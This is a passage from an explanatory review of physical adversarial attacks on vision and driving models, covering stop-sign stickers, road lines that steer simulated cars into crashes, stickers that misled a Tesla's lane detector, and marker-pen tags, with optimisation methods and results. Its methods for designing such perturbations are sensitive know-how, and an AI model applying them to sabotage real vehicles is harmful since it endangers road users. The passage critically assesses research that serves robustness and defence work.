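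However, Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for their own classifiers, so running detectors on them tested whether the attack transferred. The stickers' failure to fool detectors is therefore weak evidence about stickers designed for a detector from the start. Lu and colleagues wrote only that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical example that fools a detector. In December 2017, three of them published such evidence in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

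Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) replied with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, which adapted RP2 to make YOLO v2 fail to detect a stop sign. This detector divides the picture into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. The new loss is the highest probability of a stop sign in any box, and the search lowers it until no box passes the detection threshold.

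Early designs failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the program placed and rotated the sign at random during the search. The researchers also replaced the size term with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away.

They then filmed one sign with two rectangular stickers and another covered by a full-size poster, starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and continuing until each sign left the picture. The table gives the number of frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

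| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Stickers can therefore hide a sign from the detector they were designed for. The same stickers transferred much less reliably to Faster R-CNN, hiding the sign in fewer than one outdoor frame in five. Even these figures may be somewhat high, because they include any frames in which the detector would have missed an unmarked sign, and Eykholt and colleagues give no miss rate for unmarked signs. Their version of Faster R-CNN also had a default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, so a sign it recognised with 75 per cent confidence would count as missed.

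The short range limits what the results show about driving. A car traveling at 20 miles per hour covers 30 feet in about a second, so a driving system would normally have to detect the sign well before the point where these recordings begin. The researchers tested only the detector and left open whether the attack would affect a complete driving system.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a more practical objection. An attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down, with less effort and expertise than designing stickers would take. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing ones anyway. Unlike a bag, stickers leave the sign readable, so people may see no reason to report it. The objection is still a strong reason to doubt that stickers are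 a likely form of sabotage.

Detectors can also mislabel signs when there is no attacker. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another physical attack on Faster R-CNN, includes ordinary photographs in which the detector mislabelled stop signs with graffiti, stickers or foreign lettering.

### Edge stickers, plain rectangles and simulated rust

Later researchers have tried to make markings less conspicuous or easier to reuse. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confine the change to a thin ring along the edge of the sign, leaving clear the symbol in the middle, which drivers look at. The ring is 4 per cent as wide as the picture's shorter side and covers less than a tenth of the picture on average. A neural network generates the ring's pattern, with penalties for colours and textures that differ from the sign's own.

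In digital tests of untargeted attacks on 265 pictures of 53 kinds of sign, the best success rates over 100 rounds of training ranged from 80 to 92 per cent across four classifiers. The researchers then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, head-on and from 15 degrees to either side. The attack succeeded in 78.3 per cent of photographs against the model it was designed for and in 43 to 52 per cent against the other three. The attack weakened with distance, even over this short range.

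Ji and colleagues say that a ring-shaped sticker is easier to position when it follows the outline of the sign, which could reduce placement errors. But they printed the sign and ring together, so nobody had to fit one to the other. The pattern inside the ring also needs a printer.

Plain rectangles are much easier to make. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for one position where the same black or white sticker would fool a classifier on any sign. They used only the model's outputs and tried every position common to all the signs. For safety, they edited Street View pictures instead of marking real signs. One black rectangle made LISA-CNN label a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign as pedestrian crossings, with confidences of 87, 65 and 88 per cent. They also tried a single white sticker and four pairs of stickers. Across the six arrangements, the attack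 worked in 16 of 18 cases.

Calling these stickers universal goes beyond the evidence. Etim and Szefer chose the position using the same three pictures on which they report success, and they tested no other signs or models. The most effective single black sticker measured 40 by 50 per cent of the sign's dimensions, which comes close to simply covering the sign, and the smallest black stickers never worked. They tried every position and could have reported how far a sticker can move before it stops working, but they report only the best position.

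Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) imitate ordinary damage more closely in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*. They trained an image generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones to add cracks, rust, fading and dirt to a clean sign. A list of numbers, called a style code, controls the damage. The attack tries 30 random variations of this code at a time, keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence, and allows larger variations until the classifier gives a wrong label or the search reaches its limit.

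Across eight classifiers, the average success rate was 91 per cent on one collection of signs and 93 per cent on another. On classifiers that the attack had not used in its search, the averages ranged from 28 to 64 per cent, depending on the collection and the model used to design the damage. Unlike Eykholt and colleagues, the researchers tested whether people found the result natural. Thirty-two participants rated the signs on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the simulated damage an average of 3.66 and real signs 4.17. They rated signs attacked with a laser beam 2.17 and signs attacked with shadows 1.66.

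This attack is less useful to someone working by hand than one would expect from its success rates, because it produces a picture of rust, and nobody can make a real sign rust in a chosen pattern. Irshad and colleagues ran their physical test on printed copies of one speed limit sign, and they show example photographs but give no success rate for that test.

The attack also searches for the most harmful damage, so its success rate doesn't show how often ordinary wear causes errors. A classifier without special training still labelled 90.1 per cent of real damaged signs correctly. Adding simulated damage to its training pictures raised this to 95.4 per cent, while adding common distortions such as blur and fog gave 93.4 per cent. Training with simulated damage also raised accuracy under attack from 4.6 to 50.7 per cent on one collection of signs. The simulation may therefore be more useful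 for training classifiers than for attacking them.

### Testing one patch from many viewpoints

Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers from 15 fixed positions. *AdvScene* allows tests from many more positions by building a 3D model of a real scene from photographs, attaching a patch to an object in the model, and producing pictures from any chosen viewpoint. To check the method, the researchers printed patches for seven real objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took an average of about 305 photographs of each scene and compared them with simulated pictures from the same camera positions.

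The physical patches produced the intended label in 45.26 per cent of photographs, and the simulation predicted 45.96 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because errors in different conditions cancelled out. At distances beyond 3 metres and angles within 15 degrees of head-on, for example, the real rate was 25 per cent and the predicted rate was 42 per cent.

The simulation was much more accurate than the usual shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it onto the object. From less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side, the shortcut predicted a success rate of 60 per cent, but the real patches worked in only 0.2 per cent of pictures. Between 1 and 3 metres, patches seen from equally steep angles worked in 67 per cent of photographs, so a steep angle alone doesn't stop a patch from working.

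*AdvScene* also compares the parts of the objective that RP2 popularized. Averaging over transformations made a patch work from a wider range of viewpoints. The print penalty mainly affected the patch's printability, and total variation its smoothness. These comparisons cover the camera's position after someone has attached the patch, but not errors in attaching it.

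## Black lines on a road

The stop-sign experiments counted wrong labels and missed signs but did not measure how a car would then drive. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) put black lines on the roads of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recorded whether a simulated car crossed into the opposite lane, left the road or hit something.

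The car had an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake values without first identifying lanes or signs. CARLA came with two such models, one trained to imitate human drivers and one trained by trial and error. Boloor and colleagues focused on the imitation model because it drove better on unfamiliar streets. Besides the image, it receives the car's speed and a navigation command, such as "turn left at the next junction". The researchers chose black lines because they are simple to paint and look like skid marks, which would confuse few human drivers.

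### Turning a line into a few numbers

The researchers' program draws the lines on a transparent square canvas, which the simulator lays over the road. In the main experiments, the length, width and colour of the lines stay fixed, so a single line needs only two numbers, its position and rotation. Two parallel lines need a third number for the gap between them, and two independent lines need four, a position and rotation for each.

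To use gradients, an attacker would have to calculate how the steering changes when a line moves slightly. That calculation would have to pass through the simulator, which draws the road, moves the car according to the model's output, and draws the next picture from the car's new position. The simulator doesn't supply gradients for these steps, so Boloor and colleagues treated each drive as a black box that takes two to four numbers and returns a score after 20 to 40 seconds.

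Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) gave a different reason in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, an earlier paper on the same project. They argued that gradient attacks change pixels all over the picture, which nobody can do on a real road. This is true of ordinary digital perturbations but not of lines drawn with a differentiable rasteriser, and the simulator was the more serious obstacle.

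### Scoring a drive

A search needs a score that improves gradually. A collision either happens or doesn't, so a search that counts only collisions can't tell a near miss from a line that had no effect. Boloor and colleagues compared three scores, each calculated over the frames in which the lines are in view:

- The steering sum adds up the steering angles, with right positive and left negative. The attacker maximises it to push the car right and minimises it to push the car left.
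- The steering difference compares each angle with the angle from a drive without lines, and adds up the absolute differences.
- The path deviation measures how far the car's positions are from those on the drive without lines.

Opposite errors cancel in the steering sum. If the car normally drives straight and a line makes it steer 0.3 to the right for ten frames and 0.3 to the left for the next ten, the steering sum is 0 while the steering difference is 6. This cancellation happened on straight roads because the imitation model had trained on drives that began from randomly shifted positions and had learned to steer back after an error. A successful attack could therefore have almost the same steering sum as a failed one.

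### Why a grid search becomes too slow

The simplest search tries every combination of values on a grid. Boloor and colleagues needed about 375 trials for a single line, with positions 20 pixels apart on a canvas 200 pixels wide. They calculated that two parallel lines would take 1,440 trials at the same resolution, and two independent lines 12,960. Each new parameter multiplies the number of trials by the number of values it can take.

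They estimated that the largest grid would take about 45 days for one driving scenario. At 30 seconds a drive, 12,960 trials would take four and a half days, and 45 days would be enough for 129,600. Pairing each of 375 single lines with every other would need about 140,000 trials if order counted, so the longer estimate may be closer to the time a full search would take. A coarser grid would be faster to search but could miss designs that work only between its points.

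### How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next trial

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier drives to decide which lines to try next. A statistical model, called the surrogate, predicts the score in almost no time. For any untried pattern, it gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction.

Boloor and colleagues used a Gaussian process as the surrogate, which assumes that similar patterns have similar scores. A formula called the Matérn 5/2 kernel sets the correlation between the scores of two patterns:

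correlation = (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/(3ℓ²)) × exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

Here r is the distance between the two patterns' parameters, and ℓ is a length scale fitted during the search. The correlation is 0.99 when r is a tenth of ℓ, 0.52 when r equals ℓ, and 0.03 when r is three times ℓ. One drive therefore gives much information about very similar patterns and almost none about distant ones.

The program then picks the pattern with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its score would exceed the best score so far, y, counting any shortfall as zero:

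expected improvement = (μ − y) × Φ((μ − y)/σ) + σ × φ((μ − y)/σ)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that value. The first term is larger for patterns with high predicted scores, and the second for patterns whose scores are uncertain.

Suppose the best score so far is 10. Pattern A has a predicted score of 10.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and pattern B has a predicted score of 9 with a standard deviation of 3. The expected improvement is 0.54 for A and 0.76 for B. The program tries B next, even though B's predicted score is below the current best, because B has a fair chance of scoring much higher.

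After each drive, the program updates the surrogate and repeats the calculation. Boloor and colleagues began with 400 random patterns, then used the method to choose 600 more. Over these 1,000 drives, it found more successful patterns than grid or random search in all three driving scenarios.

### Right turns, left turns and straight roads

The table gives the percentage of the 600 chosen drives in which the car entered the opposite lane or collided with something. A single drive can count in both columns.

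| Score used in the search | Straight, opposite lane | Straight, collision | Left turn, opposite lane | Left turn, collision | Right turn, opposite lane | Right turn, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | 1.0 | 0 | 81.8 | 0 | 24.5 | 9.5 |
| Path deviation | 76.2 | 2.5 | 35.4 | 0 | 40.2 | 24.0 |
| Steering difference | 77.3 | 7.5 | 99.8 | 0 | 100 | 95.2 |

Straight driving seemed almost immune when the search used the steering sum, but when it used the steering difference, more than three quarters of the drives on the same road put the car in the opposite lane. A low success rate may therefore be due to a poor search rather than a safe model.

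Right turns were the most dangerous, with collisions in 95 per cent of drives when the search used the best score. The shape of the road may be part of the reason, since in right-hand traffic a car that fails to turn right continues across the opposite lane and off the road. With the same score, cars driving straight were in the opposite lane in the smallest share of drives. Left turns produced no collisions.

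The method chose patterns similar to ones that had already worked, so the 600 drives are not a random sample, and these percentages don't measure the chance that a pair of lines would cause a crash.

### Sending the car down another road

Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a different turn, which they call hijacking. They gave the car the navigation command for the attacker's route and recorded its steering angles. They then restored the original command and searched for lines that made the steering match the recording. A trial counted as a success only if the car took the attacker's route without a collision or other infraction.

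Choosing where the car goes is much harder than making it leave its lane. In tests of six combinations of correct and forced direction at a three-way junction, the attack was best at making the car go straight, succeeding in 25.9 per cent of trials when it should have turned right and 23.7 per cent when it should have turned left. It made the car turn right in 14.8 per cent of trials when it should have gone straight and 14.3 per cent when it should have turned left. It made the car turn left in only 1.4 per cent of trials when it should have turned right, and never when it should have gone straight.

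### Did the model treat the lines as a kerb?

To find out why the lines worked, Boloor and colleagues used network deconvolution, which traces strong activity inside a neural network back to the parts of the picture that caused it. They took the 200 strongest responses in the fifth layer of the imitation model and compared three camera frames.

On an ordinary right turn, the model responded most strongly to the double yellow line in the middle of the road and steered right (a steering value of +0.58). With black lines on the road, it responded mainly to those lines and steered left (−0.18). This pattern of responses resembled the one on an ordinary left turn, where the model responded most strongly to the kerb and steered left (−0.24). Boloor and colleagues concluded that the model had mistaken the lines for a kerb and steered away from it.

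This explanation fits the sharp swerves to the left, but it is based on the resemblance between two pictures. A stronger test would vary how much the lines look like a kerb and check whether the steering changes accordingly. If a line works because it looks like a kerb, a slightly crooked copy made by hand should often work too.

### What neighbouring patterns reveal about misplacement

The simulator places every line exactly where the search puts it. Boloor and colleagues tested different maps, weather and driving models, but they never shifted a finished design at random to imitate a painter's mistakes, so their results don't account for reproduction error.

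The grid search still offers some indirect evidence that moderate errors in position or spacing often do no harm. For right turns, the earlier paper plots the collisions caused by 375 patterns of two parallel lines. The strongest results come from patterns numbered 180 to 260, about a fifth of the total, whose rotation angles span only 25 degrees out of a possible 180. Smaller gaps between the lines worked slightly better. The successful designs were therefore mostly similar to one another, as one would expect if the attack tolerates such errors.

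The canvas is as wide as the road, so a step of 20 pixels is a tenth of the road's width, a large error for anyone painting with reasonable care. If two patterns one step apart both cause a crash, a line painted between them probably would too. But the drives don't include the positions in between, and Boloor and colleagues expect a finer grid to reveal attacks that a coarser one misses. Some successful designs may therefore fail with an error much smaller than one step. Simulating hand errors during the search, as Khachaturov and colleagues later did for marker pens, would directly measure how much error a design tolerates.

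### Gradients without driving

In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) work around the simulator's lack of gradients. They record video of the unmarked road and paste simulated rectangles into it, adjusting the rectangles' shape and colour to match each frame. They then run these frames through the driving model and calculate gradients with respect to the rectangles' coordinates and colours. Unlike Bayesian optimisation, this requires white-box access to the model.

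Recorded video doesn't show how the view would change if the car swerved. Yang and colleagues therefore record three drives, one normal and two with random steering errors, one to the left and the other to the right. They optimise the rectangles over more than one path so that the attack still works as the car tries to correct itself. The optimisation accounts for variation in the car's path but not for errors in painting the rectangles.

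The method needed 61 simulator runs: 36 to calibrate positions, 22 to calibrate colours and 3 to record the drives. Bayesian optimisation needed 1,000. The whole search took at most 2.5 hours per scenario, compared with 7 to 25 hours for Bayesian optimisation.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods in 40 scenarios with random traffic and scored the results in penalty points, such as 2 for a lane violation and 6 for hitting another vehicle. With a single black rectangle, the gradient method averaged 4.25 points and Bayesian optimisation 3.85. With five coloured rectangles, which have 35 parameters, the averages were 6.65 and 4.73. Adding rectangles raised the gradient method's average much more, which suggests that Bayesian optimisation was less effective with so many parameters to search.

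Straight roads remained the hardest to attack. With five rectangles, the gradient method scored 4.86 points on straight roads, 6.65 on left turns and 9.04 on right turns. Bayesian optimisation scored only 1.69 on straight roads, so they had seemed safer partly because that search was weaker. The designs were also less effective in conditions outside the search, with the average penalty falling from 6.65 in clear midday weather to 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset.

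### Drawn lines and lane detectors

Many driver-assistance systems first detect the lane lines and then steer between them. Sato and Chen (2021) tested four lane detectors in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. They added a drawn line to video from 20 real motorway drives and simulated the car's path with the steering software of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A black-box search chose the line's endpoints and width.

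The researchers ran two attacks for each drive, one to push the car left and one to push it right. An attack succeeded if the car moved far enough sideways to touch a lane line within 2.5 seconds, roughly a driver's reaction time. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Detector | Accuracy on unmarked test images | Simulated drives that failed without an attack | Attacks that moved the car the intended way | Attacks that moved it either way |
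|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94 | 20 | 90 | 95 |
| SCNN | 89 | 30 | 58 | 70 |
| UltraFast | 87 | 25 | 83 | 93 |
| PolyLaneNet | 72 | 5 | 30 | 48 |

LaneATT was the most accurate detector on ordinary images and the easiest to mislead in simulated driving. PolyLaneNet was the least accurate and the hardest to mislead, perhaps because it tends to predict straight lines and motorways are mostly straight. But lines designed for LaneATT moved the car in 90 per cent of drives with PolyLaneNet, almost twice the rate for lines designed for PolyLaneNet itself. This again suggests that the search for lines to mislead PolyLaneNet was weak, not that the detector is safe.

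Some of these simulated systems were unreliable, failing even without an attack. Subtracting those failures from the attack results wouldn't give a corrected rate, because Sato and Chen compared the unattacked drives with a human driver's path and the attacked drives with the unattacked simulation.

### Stickers and a real Tesla

In 2019, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent reported a test in which stickers on the road led a Tesla Model S into the oncoming lane while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was steering (Tencent Keen Security Lab, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*). CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* put the number of stickers at three.

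Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) describe an extended version of this work in *Too Good to Be Safe*. They found that the lane detector was too sensitive. It reported a lane from a faint marking that a driver would hardly notice, and the car could then follow this false lane.

The researchers call their attack black-box, but it required extensive access to the car's software. They reverse-engineered it, found where the car's computer stored the camera picture and the detected lanes, and changed the picture directly. This let them test designs without repeatedly putting stickers on a road. They scored each design by dividing the brightness of the false lane in the detector's output by the total brightness added to the camera picture, so faint markings that produced a clear lane scored highest.

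Five search methods found working designs. The best was particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate designs towards the best ones found so far. The search produced a false lane in pictures of all five places, with scores of 579 and 563 on clean ground with no distracting objects and between 108 and 315 in the other three pictures.

Jing and colleagues couldn't reproduce the calculated brightness exactly on a real surface, so they used white stickers, which stand out more. The false lane appeared in both bright and dark conditions. Rotating the stickers by 15 or 30 degrees weakened it, although these are large errors for careful placement. They didn't report how much sideways misplacement the design could tolerate.

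In the road demonstration, the car approached a crossroads where the real lane lines stopped. It followed the false lane across the junction and ended up in the oncoming lane, more than two and a half car widths off course. Jing and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

Tesla replied in 2019 that the lane attack was "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. Jing and colleagues answer that drivers may pay less attention when the car steers itself and may have too little time to react. They estimate that the swerve took 0.92 seconds, while drivers need at least 1.2 seconds to react to something unexpected. At about 40 kilometres per hour, that would mean the car was heading some 30 degrees off course throughout the swerve. A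 more gradual swerve would leave more time, but the driver would still have to notice it. Tesla's argument also doesn't apply to cars without a driver.

When Jing and colleagues reported their later findings, Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention. It didn't mention any plan to fix the problem. The car in the study was running software from 2018, so the results are weak evidence of how current Teslas behave.

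An unskilled person could easily put down the stickers, but finding out where to put them is hard. The 2019 report, as quoted by Sophos, calls the attack "simple to deploy" with materials that are easy to obtain, while Tesla, quoted in InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, said the research had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill". Jing and colleagues also began with a camera picture of the place they meant to attack, so someone who copied a published design onto another road couldn't count on the same result.

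### Tests on newer driving models

More recent experiments have mostly used printed patches instead of lines. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four end-to-end driving planners on a recorded drive. A patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a patch with a random texture left their collision rates unchanged. The random patch still had a nominal success rate of 100 per cent on one planner, so a success rate can be misleading when it doesn't measure changes in driving.

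Similarly, an attack can fool a car's vision software without affecting the rest of the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss more than 70 per cent of its targets but had no effect on the complete driving system. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) says it is still unclear how well systems that combine vision and language models withstand physical attacks.

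In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added accidental marks and other natural distractions to roads in the CARLA simulator: tyre marks, cracks, repairs, shadows and reflections. These lowered the accuracy of lane detectors by a modest 5.27 per cent on average. Shadows had the largest effect, at 7.20 per cent. Some of the distractions also caused accidents in simulated drives with OpenPilot and LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model.

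*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes printed posters that resemble a road surface but make a detector report an object that isn't there. Wrinkles and partly covered areas usually only shifted the position of the false object. Errors in overall colour were more damaging, especially for posters that closely matched the road rather than those with vivid patterns. Someone using plain black or white tape would have less trouble with colour than someone camouflaging a poster, but would still have to put the tape in the right place.

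## Straight lines copied with a marker pen

In most of the experiments on ballots, signs and roads, a printer, a stencil or a simulator put the marks in place. Khachaturov and colleagues had people draw them with pens and checked whether the copies still changed a model's output. Their markings, which they call adversarial tags, are sets of straight lines that a program fits to one photograph and a person then copies by hand. The notice for a University of Cambridge (2023) seminar on the work describes the method as requiring "nothing more complicated than a marker pen". A pen is enough to copy a tag, but designing one also takes a computer and white-box access to the model.

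The target was a classifier from the YOLOv8 family, which Ultralytics released in January 2023. Most YOLO models find objects in a scene, but a classifier gives one label to the whole picture. Ultralytics now recommends a later family, YOLO26, for new projects.

### How people misplace lines

To decide which errors a tag should tolerate, Khachaturov and colleagues drew on research into drawing. Carson, in *Drawing Accuracy, Quality and Expertise*, compared the shapes in people's drawings of a still life with a photograph of the same scene, and measured four kinds of error:

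- Orientation: a shape is tilted compared with the original.
- Proportion: its parts have the wrong sizes relative to one another.
- Scale: it is too large or too small.
- Position: it is in the wrong place.

Experts did better than novices on all four kinds of error. Drawing a solid scene in perspective is harder than copying a few flat lines, so Carson's results are a better guide to the kinds of error than to their size. The results also suggest that people overlook some errors when they judge a drawing. More than a hundred people graded the drawings. Errors of scale predicted their grades, but errors of orientation, proportion and position did not. Someone who checks a copied tag by eye might notice that it is too big but miss that it is too far to the left.

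Beginners also make large errors when the original is a flat line drawing. Tchalenko (2009), in *Segmentation and accuracy in copying and drawing*, recorded the eye and hand movements of 16 people, from beginners to experts, as they copied a drawing of a standing figure. All the beginners made marked errors of scale, proportion and shape. Only the experts divided the drawing into simple sections of line and copied them one at a time. A tag already consists of separate straight lines, so an untrained person may not need to divide it up before copying it.

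*Artists' Drawing Strategies Serve to Overcome Visual Processing Limitations* (Hertzmann and Fan, 2026) argues that copying is hard because people see detail only near the centre of their gaze and their memory of it distorts almost as soon as they look away. The hard part is finding the place on the copy that matches a place on the original, and some people draw a grid over both pictures to help with this. An unsteady hand is probably not the main problem, since novices can trace accurately.

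The details in a printed photograph can partly replace a grid for someone copying a tag. If a line in the guide runs from a dog's ear to its collar, the person can look for both on their own print. A plain cup or a blank wall has fewer landmarks, so results from printed photographs may make copying onto real objects look easier than it is.

Khachaturov and colleagues also cite a finding from *Where Do People Draw Lines?*, by Cole, Golovinskiy and colleagues, that about 75 per cent of the pixels in one artist's drawing lay within 1 mm of a line in another artist's drawing of the same object. This figure is a poor measure of how accurately untrained people copy. The 29 participants were mostly art students, with an average of six years' training, and they made the final version of each drawing by tracing over a faint picture of the object. Cole and colleagues then discarded 38 of the 208 drawings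 because the artist had not followed the object's outline closely enough. All of this makes the lines more accurate than untrained copies would be. But the artists chose which lines to draw, so some of the distances reflect different choices rather than inaccurate drawing.

They also draw on a finding about difficulty with horizontal lines. *The Selective Inability to Draw Horizontal Lines* (Grossi et al., 1998) describes a single patient with degenerative dementia who had trouble constructing horizontal lines but not vertical or oblique ones. Grossi and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this pattern. Her case gives no reason to avoid horizontal lines in a tag that healthy people will copy.

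### Drawing lines that gradients can move

To improve a tag with gradients, a program must calculate how the model's loss changes when one end of a line moves. Ordinary drawing software makes this impossible because it rounds lines to whole pixels. If a line moves by a hundredth of a pixel, usually no pixel changes, so the gradient is zero. If it moves a little further, a pixel switches abruptly from white to black.

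Mihai and Hare (2021) solved this problem in *Differentiable Drawing and Sketching* with a differentiable rasteriser, which shades each pixel as a smooth function of its distance from the line. Khachaturov and colleagues used this rasteriser for their tags.

Suppose a line runs from a starting point s to an end point e. For a pixel at position n, the program first finds the nearest point on the line:

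t = (n − s) · (e − s) / |e − s|²

nearest point = s + t × (e − s)

The raised dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two horizontal distances, multiplies the two vertical distances, and adds the results. The value of t is 0 at the start of the line and 1 at the end. If t comes out below 0 or above 1, the program uses 0 or 1, because the line stops at its ends. With d as the distance from the pixel to the nearest point, the shade is

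darkness = exp(−d² / σ²)

where σ is about 0.55 times the thickness of the line. A darkness of 1 means full ink and 0 means none.

For example, if a line 3 pixels thick runs from (10, 10) to (50, 10), its nearest point to the pixel at (30, 12) is (30, 10). That point is halfway along the line, so t is 0.5, and it is 2 pixels away, so d is 2. The pixel's darkness is 0.23. If the whole line moves one pixel closer, the darkness rises to 0.69. Smaller movements also change the darkness, by smaller amounts, so the gradient is no longer zero.

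For each pixel, the program then multiplies two slopes: how much the pixel changes when an end of the line moves, and how much the loss changes when the pixel changes. It adds up these products over all pixels to get one slope for each of the line's four coordinates. Pixels near one end of the line mostly affect the slopes for that end's coordinates. Pixels in the middle affect the slopes for both ends equally, because moving either end sideways by one pixel moves the middle by half a pixel.

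When lines overlap, the program combines their shades with this formula:

combined darkness = 1 − (1 − first line) × (1 − second line) × …

If two lines each give a pixel a darkness of 0.6, their combined darkness is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. The combined darkness never exceeds 1, and the order of the lines doesn't matter. To put black lines on a photograph, a program can multiply each pixel's colour values by one minus the combined darkness.

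Lines drawn this way are slightly blurred, unlike most pen lines. Mihai and Hare point out that a program can use blurred lines during the search and switch to sharp ones for the finished picture. The rasteriser can also draw curves, but a straight line is defined by just its two endpoints, and anyone with a ruler can copy it.

### Generating many lines and keeping a few

The gradient can improve a line that starts in a useful place, but it seldom moves a line across the picture. In the example above, the darkness 10 pixels from the line is about 10⁻¹⁶, so even a very sensitive pixel there has almost no effect on the gradient. Mihai and Hare's method gives every pixel some influence in principle, but they note that the limited precision of computer arithmetic removes much of it.

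Khachaturov and colleagues therefore used a generate-and-prune search. The program generates random lines and keeps only those that most disturb the model's answer. It then uses gradients to refine their positions, because random placement explores the whole picture but would rarely get these small adjustments right.

Generating many random lines makes it more likely that at least one starts close enough to a good position. If each line has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

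Pruning also keeps the tag short, which saves work for the person copying it. But two lines may be useful only as a pair, and if the program tests each line separately, it may discard both. A tag of that length might therefore work on the picture even if the search fails to find one.

### The robust loss

Khachaturov and colleagues designed some tags with the ordinary loss and others with a robust loss, which applies expectation over transformation to the mistakes people make when drawing. At each step of the search, the program does the following:

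1. It makes four copies of the current design.
2. It shifts the ends of the lines in each copy at random, by amounts that depend on a factor of 0.05.
3. It draws each copy on the photograph and erases 25 per cent of the drawn pixels.
4. It averages the loss over the four pictures and uses the gradient of this average to adjust the original design.

Averaging four samples only halves the random error of a single sample, so the estimate is rough, but lucky and unlucky samples tend to balance out over a long search.

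The factor of 0.05 is easier to judge as a distance. YOLOv8 classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, according to Ultralytics' documentation. If positions run from 0 at one edge of the picture to 1 at the other, a shift of 0.05 is 0.05 × 224, or about 11 pixels. The table converts this shift to millimetres for prints of three widths.

| Width of the print | Width of one pixel | Shift of 0.05 |
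|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 0.45 mm | 5 mm |
| 200 mm | 0.89 mm | 10 mm |
| 600 mm | 2.7 mm | 30 mm |

Some graphics programs instead number positions from −1 to 1, which halves these distances for the same factor. Even an error of 2.5 mm on a print 100 mm wide is visible, and it is more than twice the 1 mm threshold that Cole and colleagues used. The robust loss therefore allows for fairly careless copying of a small picture. On a larger print it allows for larger errors, which helps if people's errors stay the same size in millimetres. It helps less if the errors grow with the picture, as they may when someone judges proportions by eye.

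Shifting the ends of lines can produce all four of Carson's errors. If both ends of a line move the same way, the line is in the wrong position. If they move sideways in opposite directions, it has the wrong orientation, and if they move towards each other, it is too short. Different shifts for different lines distort the tag's proportions. The same sideways shifts tilt a short line more than a long one. If the ends of a line 80 pixels long each move 11.2 pixels sideways in opposite directions, the line turns by about 16 degrees, while a line twice as long turns by about 8 degrees.

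Random shifts may still underestimate the common mistake of copying the whole pattern correctly but too far to one side. If each end moves independently, the movements largely cancel out. A tag of eight lines has 16 ends, so the pattern's average movement is typically a quarter of a single end's. If each end typically shifts by 5 mm, the whole pattern moves by little more than 1 mm. Also shifting all the lines together during the search would make the tag more robust to this mistake.

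Erasing pixels imitates a pen that skips, but if the missing pixels are scattered at random, the model will probably respond much as it would to a slightly paler line, because convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels in their first layers. A real pen is more likely to leave one long gap, and a person may stop a line too early. Either error removes a whole piece of the design. The robust loss also doesn't account for changes in camera angle or lighting.

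### More lines on the digital pictures

Khachaturov and colleagues first drew the tags digitally, so every line was exactly in place. The second column of the table gives the percentage of pictures on which the tag changed the model's label to any other label. For comparison, the last column gives the percentages expected if each line had an independent 15.2 per cent chance of changing the label.

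| Lines in the tag | Labels changed | Coordinates to adjust | Expected from independent lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% | 4 | 15.2% |
| 4 | 54.8% | 16 | 48.3% |
| 9 | 81.8% | 36 | 77.3% |
| 12 | 87.8% | 48 | 86.2% |

A single line seldom changes the label, but four lines change it on more than half the pictures. Each line after that adds less. Between one line and four, that share rises by about 13 percentage points per line, compared with 2 points per line between nine and twelve.

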